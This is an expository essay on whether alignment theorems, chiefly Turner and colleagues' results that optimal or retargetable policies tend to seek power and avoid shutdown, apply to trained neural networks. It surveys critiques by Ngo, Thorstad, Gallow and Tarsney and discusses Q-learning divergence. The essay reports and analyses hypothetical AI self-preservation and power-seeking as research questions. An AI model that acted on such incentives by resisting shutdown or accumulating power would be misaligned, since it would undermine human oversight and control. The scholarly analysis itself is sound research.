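# Where abstract alignment theorems break when carried over to trained neural networks

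## Theorems, trained networks and the assumptions that connect them

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing so as they become more capable. Much of the field is experimental, but a smaller part relies on theorems. For instance, mathematicians have proved that in certain idealised environments most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open, and that no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will behave well. Some writers use such results to argue that advanced AI will probably be dangerous, and others to argue that a particular design will be safe.

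Few people dispute the mathematics of alignment theorems, but many dispute whether the theorems apply to trained neural networks. Each theorem is about a formal model, a set of precisely defined mathematical objects such as a finite decision process or a collection of labelling functions. The neural networks that worry people come out of a long training process that nobody designed to match the model, so they may differ from it.

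### How a language model is made

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters; a large language model has billions of them. The input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The output is a probability for every token that could come next. Developers start from random parameters and begin with pretraining. They run the network over an enormous body of text and compute a loss at each position: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. A method called gradient descent then reduces the loss. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise as each parameter increased, and the training program moves every parameter a small step the other way:

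θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. Pretraining repeats this step over trillions of tokens.

Fine-tuning applies the same rule to a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically conversations in which an assistant answers well. Reinforcement learning works differently. The model produces answers of its own, and a scoring procedure, the reward function, gives each answer a number. The number may come from a second network that predicts which answers human raters would prefer, or from a program that checks whether a piece of code passes its tests. In the simplest version the update is

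θ ← θ + η (R − b) ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

where R is the score, b is the average score and π(answer | prompt) is the probability that the model gives to the answer. Answers that score above average become more probable and the rest become less so. The reward function is thus a tool for strengthening and weakening behaviour. Whether the finished network has anything that deserves the name of a goal, and whether that goal is the reward, are further questions that the update rule leaves open.

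### Policies, rewards and utilities

A policy is a rule that determines which action a system takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

Many of the theorems concern policies in a Markov decision process, or MDP. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, gives the standard definition. An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting distribution, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability for each next state that depends only on the present state and action. It also has a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The value of taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

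q(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state, for any action. Reward in an MDP defines which policies are optimal, whereas in training it is a signal for changing parameters, and the resulting network may be far from optimal.

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that an agent's choices among gambles can be described as picking the one with the highest probability-weighted average of these numbers. An agent can fit this description without ever being trained on a reward, and training a network on a reward does not guarantee that it fits any utility function.

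Text generation by a language model can be made to fit the definition of a finite MDP, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and texts of 1,000 tokens allow 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Theorems about finite MDPs therefore apply to this environment, but they do not establish which policy gradient descent will find in it.

### Bridge assumptions

A theorem's conclusion holds for any objects that meet its hypotheses. Applying it to a real trained network requires a bridge assumption, which is the claim that the network resembles the formal model closely enough in the respect the conclusion needs. The theorem does not prove this assumption. If the assumption is false, the theorem does not support the conclusion about the network, but that conclusion might still be true for some other reason.

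The bridge assumptions in alignment arguments are mostly of four kinds.

- The system behaves like an ideal decision-maker. Example: optimal policies tend to seek power in certain MDPs, so a trained network will seek power too.
- Training picks goals or functions in the proportions that the theorem's measure gives them. Example: no-free-lunch theorems weigh all possible learning problems equally, so no learner is better than another on the problems people actually have.
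- Observed behaviour reveals one stable set of preferences. Example: a chatbot's answers to some hundreds of either-or questions fit a utility function, so that function will also govern what the chatbot does elsewhere.
- A worst case over all inputs or programs stands for ordinary use. Example: no algorithm can recognise every harmful program, so engineers cannot check the one program in front of them.

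A single argument may need several of these assumptions. Measurements can provide evidence about all of them, but different assumptions need different measurements. For example, measuring how consistent a model's choices are does little to show which functions gradient descent favours.

### A small case: Q-learning with a table and with a network

Reinforcement learning also has a case where the theorem is clear, the assumption that fails in trained networks is known, and researchers have measured the consequences.

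Q-learning is a method for finding an optimal policy by trial and error. It keeps a table with one entry, q(s, a), for each pair of state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the program changes one entry:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [r + γ max q(s′, b) − q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions b available in s′, and α is a step size. Suppose the entry is 2, the reward is 1, the largest entry in the next state is 4, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and the update moves the entry halfway there, to 3.3.

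Theorists have known since the early 1990s that this converges. Zhang's version assumes a finite number of states and actions, data gathered by a fixed policy that keeps returning to every state-action pair without falling into a rigid cycle, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. Every entry then approaches its optimal value with probability 1. The proof uses an operation T that replaces each entry with the reward plus γ times the expected best entry in the next state. If two tables differ by at most d in any entry, their best next entries also differ by at most d, as do the averages of those entries, and multiplying by γ leaves a difference of at most γd. Repeating T therefore brings every table closer to the one table that T leaves unchanged, which holds the optimal values. Actual updates use one random sample where T uses an expectation, but the shrinking step sizes let that noise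 average out. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) adds that the policy of always taking the action with the highest entry also becomes optimal, because once every entry is accurate to within half the gap between the best action and the next best, the highest entry belongs to a best action.

For an Atari game, the table would need an entry for every possible screen, which no computer could store. Engineers therefore use a neural network that computes the value from the screen. The update is much the same, but changing a parameter to correct one value now changes others too. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain the danger with an example that has two states and a single adjustable number, w. The estimated value of the first state is w, that of the second is 2w, and the first leads to the second. All rewards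 are zero, so the right answer is w = 0. If only the first state is updated, w changes in proportion to γ·2w − w, or (2γ − 1)w, which pushes it away from zero whenever γ is above one half. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so a w of 1 grows to about 2,200 after a hundred updates. With a table, the same updates would bring the first entry to 0.9 times the second, where it would stay.

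The example needs three ingredients together: function approximation, which uses shared parameters where the table had separate entries; bootstrapping, which updates an estimate from other estimates; and off-policy learning, which trains on data that some other policy produced. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, call this combination the deadly triad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an earlier six-state counterexample that Baird built in 1995, in which the parameters of even a linear approximator grow without bound. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) locates the break in the proof's shrinking argument, because the contraction that holds for tables may fail when an approximator replaces them. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists "assuming tabular convergence transfers to neural networks" among the practical pitfalls.

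Q-learning with networks can still work without the guarantee. A deep Q-network learned to play many Atari games with all three ingredients present. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether the divergence seen in the counterexamples also occurs in such networks. They trained variants of the deep Q-network on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three runs of each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. Under the plain Q-learning update, 61% of runs produced estimates above that bound. Estimates often rose past a million and then came back down, but no run diverged without limit.

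The researchers had expected larger networks to behave more like tables and so to be more stable. Under plain Q-learning the larger networks were less stable (67% of runs produced impossible values, against 53% for small ones), although the best-performing agents used large networks. Impossible values generally went with poor play, but some runs played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, apparently because the ranking of the actions was preserved. Computing the targets from a separate, occasionally refreshed copy of the network made impossible values much rarer. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) later used that technique, with a cap on the estimates, to prove a new guarantee, but only for linear approximators. The networks were less stable than the convergence theorem would suggest and more stable than the counterexamples would suggest,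 so experiments were needed to find out how they behave.

Developers of language models mostly use reinforcement learning methods that adjust the policy directly, as in the update rule given earlier, so the problems with Q-learning are not themselves evidence about these models.

### What rigour secures

Economists have argued about unrealistic models for much longer than alignment researchers have, and the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright has studied when such models are useful. Cartwright (2007), in *The vanity of rigour in economics*, compares an economic model to Galileo's experiments with rolling balls. Galileo was justified in polishing the plane to remove friction, because this let him see the effect of gravity. But other unrealistic assumptions can be totally misleading, and economic theory may make them hard to avoid. Cartwright (2025), in the lecture *Is Economics Queen of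 the Social Sciences?*, holds that exact results are available only in "small worlds", settings where one's theory covers every factor that matters and can be used to calculate their joint effect. One of the lecture's examples is Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is right with the same probability, above one half, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Applying the theorem therefore depends on knowing how competent the voters are, which the theorem can't establish. Cartwright advises treating such results, when applied to the world, as tendency principles, which describe what a factor tends to contribute and leave open what will happen. That seems a reasonable way to read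 many alignment theorems too, provided one also asks what other factors are acting on the system.

Errors in the deduction itself are becoming easier to rule out. Zhang's paper proves the convergence of Q-learning in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. As a reason for checking proofs this way, Zhang cites a peer-reviewed paper on a related algorithm in which a major result turned out to be wrong. The project took three months of part-time work with help from language models, and in November 2025 Zhang judged that the models could not have done it with little human help. Progress since then has been fast. In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Anthropic presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which its model Claude wrote in 11 days. Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al.,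 2026) reported that 1,000 AI agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, starting from definitions, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier work. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reported that dozens of agents under human direction took 24 days to check the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

Formalizing a theorem in Lean can help identify bridge assumptions, because a Lean proof must state every hypothesis it uses. Axiom's project found hypotheses that the published arguments had left out. A formal version of an alignment theorem would likewise list every condition a real system has to meet for the theorem to apply. A proof checker can't test whether the system meets those conditions. Zhang's theorem, for example, has been checked in Lean but is still about finite tables, not networks.

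### A dispute about incentives and proof

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a sweeping version of the complaint in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects AI to be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if the present trend continues, according to a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and he accepts that AI systems could come to seek power. But he rejects the claim that they inevitably will, which he thinks mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for a proof. He singles out one hidden assumption, that a model single-mindedly pursues one coherent, narrow goal, and replies that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex. In the terms used above, he denies that trained networks resemble ideal decision-makers.

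One reply in the online discussion that followed was that the incentives are real whatever today's models are like. On this view, reasoning about power and optimal play works well in economics, biology and computer security, and if it predicts little about current AI, that is because current AI is not yet very powerful. Either a system that never came to seek power would be too weak for what people want from it, or somebody could build a stronger one that did seek power. Amodei's defenders answered with the example of a programming agent. It might understand that taking over the world would raise the odds of finishing its software and still just write the code, because training had shaped it to write code, not to maximise the probability that the software exists.

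The reply has some force, because present models are weak evidence about much stronger ones. But it still needs a bridge assumption. It replaces a claim about present networks with a claim about any system capable enough to matter, and no theorem about optimal policies proves that claim either. Markets and evolution select strongly for whatever wins. Researchers would have to study training to find out how far gradient descent does the same, particularly when developers reward agents for results on longer and longer tasks.

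## The theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. An agent that wants to prove theorems and an agent that wants to make paperclips would both do better if they stayed switched on and had more computers. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued for it informally, and critics answered that they were projecting human ambitions onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to settle part of this dispute with mathematics. They proved that in many Markov decision processes, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and to avoid shutdown. The theorem makes precise the incentives that Amodei called vague, but it is harder to tell whether any trained network has them.

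### Visit distributions and POWER

The paper's running example is an environment with eight states. From the starting state the agent can go left, go right or shut down, and it can never return to the start. The shutdown state leads only to itself. Going left takes the agent through an entrance to two states, L1 and L2. It can stay in L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it must move to L1. Going right takes it through another entrance to R1 and R2, where it can stay in either state or move between them.

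A policy's visit distribution records how many times the agent will be in each state, with a visit t steps from now counted as γᵗ. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent starts in R1. If it stays there forever, it makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 visits to R1. If it moves to R2 and stays, it makes 1 visit to R1 and 9 to R2, and if it alternates, it makes about 5.3 and 4.7. The value of a policy is the sum of each state's visits multiplied by that state's reward. The set of all visit distributions available from a state s, written F(s), describes everything the agent can do from s, whatever the rewards are. Some of these distributions can be ignored when looking for an optimal policy. For instance, alternating between R1 and R2 is never strictly better than staying in whichever has the higher reward.

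Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging the value of the best policy over a probability distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of an optimal policy for the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the discounted total into an average per step, so that POWER stays bounded as γ approaches 1.

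Suppose that the reward of each state is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state can only stay there, so V* is R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R leaves γR/(1 − γ), multiplying by the factor in front leaves R, and POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. An agent in R1 will spend every later step in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two draws. The larger draw is below x with probability x², so its density is 2x and its average is ∫₀¹ 2x² dx = 2/3. The POWER of L1 is between these two values, because an agent there can collect the reward of L2 only at every other step. It is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

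### What "most reward functions" means

These numbers depend on the uniform distribution. Under a distribution that always assigns reward 1 to shutdown and 0 to every other state, the shutdown state would have the highest possible POWER. A claim about what optimal policies tend to do therefore needs a way of counting reward functions that does not favour one distribution.

Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" using permutations of the states, which reassign the same reward values among them. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all functions these permutations produce. If the eight states have eight different rewards, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members, but if one state earns 1 and the rest earn 0, it has only eight. A comparison such as "going right is better than going left" holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members make right strictly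 better as make left strictly better. The definition extends to probability distributions over reward functions in the same way.

This is a weaker majority than the word "most" suggests. In the orbit where a single state earns 1, going right is better in three cases (the 1 falls on the right entrance, R1, or R2), and going left is better in three (the 1 falls on the left entrance, L1, or L2). In the orbit where a single state earns 0 and all the others earn 1, right is better in two cases (the 0 falls on the left entrance or L1), left is better in one (the 0 falls on the right entrance), and the other five are ties.

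In every orbit, at least as many reward functions make going right better as make going left better. The proof pairs reward functions using the permutation φ that swaps each state on the left with its counterpart on the right. Take any reward function R that makes going left strictly better, and let v be the value of the best route on the left. After the swap, the right branch contains a copy of that route, also worth v. Each route on the left now has the rewards of a right-hand route that was worth less than v, so right is better under the swapped function. Different functions have different swapped versions, which proves the claim. The pairing does not work in the other direction, because the left branch has no copy of moving to R2 and staying there.

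Both main results generalise this argument. First, if F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), after relabelling some states, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions of reward. Second, if the futures after one action contain a copy of the futures after another, and the agent can reach those futures only through these two actions, then the first action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the second. Both results hold at every discount factor.

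Exact copies are rare, as "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges, so the paper adds a theorem for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. For these agents, only the places where they can settle matter. They tend not to settle in any given state, and shutdown is usually a single state. If an agent could settle in any of a thousand other states, and all the rewards came independently from the same distribution, shutdown would be the best choice about once in a thousand times. The paper uses Pac-Man as an example. Dying leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of cycles within reach, so most reward functions over the game's states make staying alive optimal, even though most of them don't resemble the real score.

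A route that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal, and the appendix gives an example. With uniformly distributed rewards, one route leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3, yet the first route is optimal only a third of the time. POWER is an average over reward functions, so a large gain on a few of them can outweigh a small loss on many.

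### What the theorem assumes

Applying these results to a trained network takes at least four assumptions.

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The policy is optimal for its reward function.
- The agent's options really do have the structure of copies that the proof needs.
- Every permutation of a reward function counts equally.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges most of this. It anticipates "future work to translate our theory from optimal policies to learned, real-world policies" and cautions that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. A footnote grants that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice. The paper also notes that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

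Optimality is a strong assumption. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so by the definition of POWER anyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win. The paper's appendix describes a state from which one action leads to one valuable outcome, another action to a second, and an astronomically large number of other actions to a third. An agent learning by trial and error would never find the first two. The paper also defines a version of POWER for such limited agents, based on the best policy the agent knows about, but the main theorems are not about that version.

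Turner nevertheless drew a large conclusion from the theorem in a September 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, suggesting that only a very small set of objective functions would lead a maximising AI to choose a non-catastrophic outcome. Turner also doubted that maximising an objective was the right way to think about human goals or the AI we should want.

### Ngo and Turner on optimal policies

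Turner and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued online about whether we can learn anything about trained policies from optimal ones. Ngo accepted that a highly intelligent agent with no goals yet would probably develop convergent instrumental goals if trained on a random reward function. But developers start with a randomly initialised network, and he argued that training one on a random reward would probably leave it stuck in a local optimum early on, so it would never come to think in terms of goals.

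Ngo's deeper complaint was that an optimal policy is the wrong thing to study. A human who was optimal for reproductive fitness would presumably be born knowing an enormous amount, but that doesn't help predict what people do. An optimal policy stored in a table is a cheat sheet that happens to match a skilled player's behaviour in very simple cases. An optimal policy for an environment anything like the real world would require infinite computation.

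Turner's first defence was that developers often use algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy. Turner admitted that the proofs cover only tabular algorithms, which nobody uses for serious applications. Q-learning supports Ngo on this point, since its convergence guarantee no longer held once a neural network replaced the table.

Turner's second defence was better because it does not assume optimality. Given a random reward function, a person can usually think of a plan that scores higher than letting the agent die, so a system at least as clever should be able to as well. Similarly, an amateur who can't predict how Garry Kasparov will open a chess game can still be confident that he won't allow checkmate in two moves. On this view, the theorem describes an advantage so large and so common that even an imperfect planner would notice it.

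The theorem's conclusion carries over to a trained network only if the network chooses its plans by how well they serve a goal of the relevant kind. Ngo replied that instrumental convergence concerns the goals a network has learned, which may be distributed very differently from reward functions. Perhaps gradient descent is good at producing agents that follow rules but bad at producing ones that plan for outcomes. Networks trained on almost any reward could then do well without seeking power. Turner agreed that this was important, but still thought that researchers should first understand optimal agents and then ask which of their reasons for seeking power also apply to limited agents.

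Turner later conceded Ngo's main point, that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, and wrote that failing to listen to Ngo had been a serious error that made the research much less useful. Turner kept the theorems but reinterpreted them as results about the utility functions that an agent uses internally when it plans. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) also proved a more general theorem that does not require optimality.

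### Thorstad's objections

Even without assuming optimality, the argument still has to get from a count of reward functions to a prediction about a particular system. The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes this step in two papers. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five challenges to such theorems, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) focuses on three.

Both papers begin by separating three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to conflate. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals. The second, which is stronger, is that many agents would pursue power. The third is stronger still, and the argument for catastrophe needs it: many agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob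 a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Thorstad's first objection, premise shifting, is that the theorem supports a weaker claim than the one needed. It concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, whereas Turner and colleagues present the claim that optimal policies would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents only as a conjecture. The gain in POWER also shrinks as options are added. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that can settle in any one of n states has POWER of n/(n + 1), so nine options already give it 0.90 and ninety more bring it only to 0.99. That an agent prefers more options to fewer is therefore weak evidence of how much it would sacrifice to get them.

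An older theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015, deals more directly with resources. They modelled a universe divided into regions, with an agent that maximises the sum of its utilities over them. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it will strip that region of resources whenever it can use them better elsewhere. Even an agent that cares about the region will do so if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. Thorstad points out that the model doesn't specify how much the agent cares about the region where people live. If its designers gave that region a high enough weight, the same mathematics would imply that the agent moves resources into it.

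The Dreamland objection concerns the counting itself. In this example, the single shutdown state is replaced by Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move between any two states but can never leave. All of these states stand for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available on the left and on the right, and the theorem then implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. With 98 states in Dreamland, two on the right, and rewards drawn independently from one continuous distribution, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward would prefer Dreamland 98% of the time.

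Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. Defenders can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case developers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would regard all those states as much the same and value them alike, but then they give up the assumption that made shutdown look unattractive, that each state gets its own reward regardless of what it represents.

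The second answer is surely right, and it considerably weakens the counting argument, because the number of states an option contains depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. A defender can reply that only the distinctions that matter to an agent's goals should count, and that the world outside contains many more of these than a room for counting sheep. That is plausible for many goals, but it is a claim about which goals agents will have, and the theorem does not establish it.

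Thorstad's third objection in the later paper is that facts about permuted values may not predict what a given agent does. For example, an agent in the eight-state environment that values shutdown at 3, L1 and L2 at 2, R1 and R2 at 1, and everything else at 0 will shut itself down. It would go right if the values of shutdown and R2 were swapped, but it acts on the values it has. The swap matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the swapped values, which depends on its training, and the model leaves training out.

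Thorstad compares this to a choice between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her. Most permutations of a decent person's values over these outcomes rank a crime highest. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that proportion without making a decent person more dangerous.

This seems to me the right objection to equal counting, but its comparison with people also needs evidence. A decent person's values are robust because upbringing and human nature reliably produce them, and whether training produces values as reliably is the point in dispute. Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and receiving a refusal with sensible moral reasons. This one conversation shows that a model can recognise a bad plan, but it is weak evidence about how a system would act after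 long training on results.

### What Gallow and Tarsney grant

Two other philosophers have asked what follows if we grant that an AI's goals are random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns probabilities to the desires Sia might have. Gallow assumes that Sia's expected liking for every outcome is the same, that the probabilities are symmetric around that expected value, and that learning how much Sia likes one outcome gives no information about the rest. Under these assumptions, in a one-off choice between any two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either.

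Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or will face later choices. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to preserve its present desires in many simple decisions, and to make choices that allow more choices later. The third bias is close to what Turner and colleagues found. Suppose a game offers Sia a different prize each day for ten days, and taking a prize ends the game. If Sia's desires for the prizes are drawn independently from the same distribution, Sia will take the first prize only if it wants that prize more than the other nine, which happens one time in ten.

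Gallow denies that this amounts to a drive for survival or power. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which kills Sia one time in six and otherwise offers the same choice again. Playing leads to more later choices, so the bias favours playing. The case is contrived, but it shows that keeping options open and staying alive are separate aims that coincide only in some environments. Getting rid of humans might reduce Sia's options, since other agents tend to give Sia more decisions to make. Gallow also warns against inferring that an outcome is likely because it is more likely than another. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

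Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. Tarsney drops per-step rewards and studies finite decision trees that end in outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities are random: every permutation of them is equally likely, every range of them has positive probability, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that it could bring about.

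Tarsney then proves that some kinds of power are convergent. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose it. If it extends the other position's lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. This gives a defender an answer to Gallow's remark that useful power is trivially worth having if it requires no sacrifice, because an agent that strictly prefers the stronger position will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Survival fits the pattern, with some idealisation, because a dead agent has one lottery left and a living agent could usually bring about the same lottery by doing nothing.

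Most real choices, however, close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney shows that looser comparisons, which allow relabelling as Turner and colleagues do, still yield weaker forms of convergence. But no ranking of all positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. For example, suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out one outcome and have an equal chance of each of the other nine. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leave each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is content with everything except one disaster expects a utility of 1 from the first position and 11/12 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome expects 1/9 from the first and 3/12 from the second, so which position gives more useful power depends on what kind of goals agents have.

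Gallow and Tarsney differ partly in what they count as an outcome. Gallow lets Sia care about the action itself, so calculating digits of π without interruption and doing so after seizing the world's computers are different outcomes with independent values. Under that assumption, one option never strictly includes another, so Tarsney's strongest results don't apply. Tarsney accepts that an agent might be averse to seeking power as such, so we can't be certain what it will choose. But Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about the agent's goals, it is just as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so the overall tendency to seek power may remain.

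Tarsney's strongest argument for the thesis concerns extreme power. An agent able to bring about any outcome with certainty can do at least as well, by its own standards, as it could in any other position. Near-absolute power is almost as good, and this holds without counting reward functions or knowing the agent's goals. So if a future system had a good chance of near-absolute power, the gaps in the ranking would matter much less. The system might still decline if it expected to do nearly as well without power, or if the attempt required giving up too much. The theorems would predict little in a world with many competing agents, where none can hope for such dominance and trying for it is dangerous.

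Defenders also don't need to show as strong a tendency toward power-seeking as critics sometimes demand. Tarsney remarks that an even chance of the first superintelligent agent showing power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about. This is a fair reply to Gallow's point that the biases are modest, but it does not answer Thorstad. The odds come from treating goals as random, and Tarsney says that nothing in the paper supports treating the goals of actual AI systems that way.

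## The more general theorem and its use to predict trained agents

A theorem about optimal policies is easy to dismiss because nobody expects a trained network to be optimal in a complex environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore drops the assumption of optimality. Its theorem applies to any decision-making procedure, skilful or not, that can be redirected from a small set of outcomes to a larger one by changing its settings. This covers far more systems than the first theorem does, but the argument still relies on counting settings.

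### Retargetable decisions

A decision procedure here has a parameter θ, a list of numbers that determines what it aims for, such as a utility for each outcome or a reward for each state. f(A | θ) is the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in the set A. Permutations and orbits work as they did for reward functions, and φθ is the result of applying the permutation φ to θ.

The procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation reverses every preference for A. That is, for every θ:

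if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φθ) < f(B | φθ)

The pairing argument from the eight-state environment then shows that, in each orbit, at least as many parameters favour B as favour A.

Often several permutations work. The procedure is n-fold retargetable if, in each orbit, n permutations each turn every parameter that favours A into one that favours B, and no two of them ever produce the same parameter. The permuted parameters must also be ones that the modeller allows, which matters when training rules out some goals. Suppose k parameters in an orbit favour A. The permutations then produce n non-overlapping groups of k parameters that favour B, so at least nk parameters favour B. Leaving out ties, that is at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit. Turner and colleagues had conjectured a result of this kind. If going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, they expected it to be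 better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

### Six utility functions for Pac-Man

Suppose Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can get either a cherry or an apple. A is the set containing only death, and B contains the two fruits. Take a utility function with the values 10, 5 and 0. The table shows its whole orbit. Each entry gives the utilities of death, the cherry and the apple, in that order.

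| Death has the highest utility | After swapping death and cherry | After swapping death and apple |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0, 10, 5 | 5, 0, 10 |

An agent that maximises utility dies in the two cases on the left and survives in the other four. Each of two swaps turns every case of death into one of survival, and the two never produce the same case. The agent is therefore twofold retargetable and survives in at least two thirds of the orbit.

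An agent that minimises utility gets the same ratio, because death has the lowest utility in two of the six cases and a fruit has it in the other four. A Boltzmann chooser, which picks each outcome with probability proportional to e raised to its utility, also gets this ratio, and in four cases it survives more than 99% of the time. A satisficer picks at random among outcomes that meet a threshold. If the threshold is a utility of 3, it always survives when death is worth 0 and has an even chance of dying otherwise, so death is never more likely than survival.

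Picking one of the three outcomes at random also meets the condition. The probability of survival is 2/3 whatever the utilities are, so there is no preference for death to reverse. A rule that always chooses death fails the condition because rearranging the utilities never changes its choice.

These examples show that the theorem assumes little about an agent. The agents want different things or nothing at all, yet they survive under most settings because survival includes two outcomes and death only one. It would be odd to say that a random chooser seeks power. Turner and Tadepalli's phrase "tend to" describes a pattern across settings, which can exist even if no agent is trying to survive.

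### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. At the start, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose the parameter assigns a reward to each of these first actions, and the agent picks the action with the highest reward. The agent is then fourfold retargetable from going down to the other four actions, so going down is best for at most a fifth of the parameters in each orbit, ignoring ties.

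Now suppose that every action except going down leads to death. If the parameter assigns rewards to final outcomes rather than to actions, most settings make going down optimal, because it keeps more outcomes available. The theorem therefore supports opposite predictions about the same first move, depending on whether the agent's settings concern actions or outcomes. It is not obvious which applies to a network trained to be honest and follow instructions. Turner and Tadepalli consider their results less worrying for agents that are retargetable only over actions, although they think such agents would also be less useful.

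For longer plans, the paper considers what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player leaves the first room, because the player can then reach more places and carry more combinations of items. A planner that could bring about whichever final screen has the highest reward would therefore leave the room under most reward functions.

A learning algorithm may explore too little for changes in the reward to redirect its policy. Suppose the reward depends only on which items the player holds at the end. The deep Q-network, the Atari-playing system from 2015, explores so little that it never learns to leave the first room, however the rewards are permuted, so its training is not retargetable away from that room. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it trained a policy that stayed in the first room for the key, the key must have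 been worth more than the sword, and swapping their rewards would train a policy that leaves to get the sword. Go-Explore, which remembers how to return to places it has found, can reach many more combinations of items and should be more retargetable still.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this that better training methods are generally more retargetable. A useful method has to work for many tasks, so changing the reward has to change what the agent achieves. They think present agents are not dangerous, because these agents cannot learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. They also speculate that a highly capable agent may pursue goals represented inside the network, and that different rewards would train different goals. If so, they conclude, advanced reinforcement learning would produce policies that tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function.

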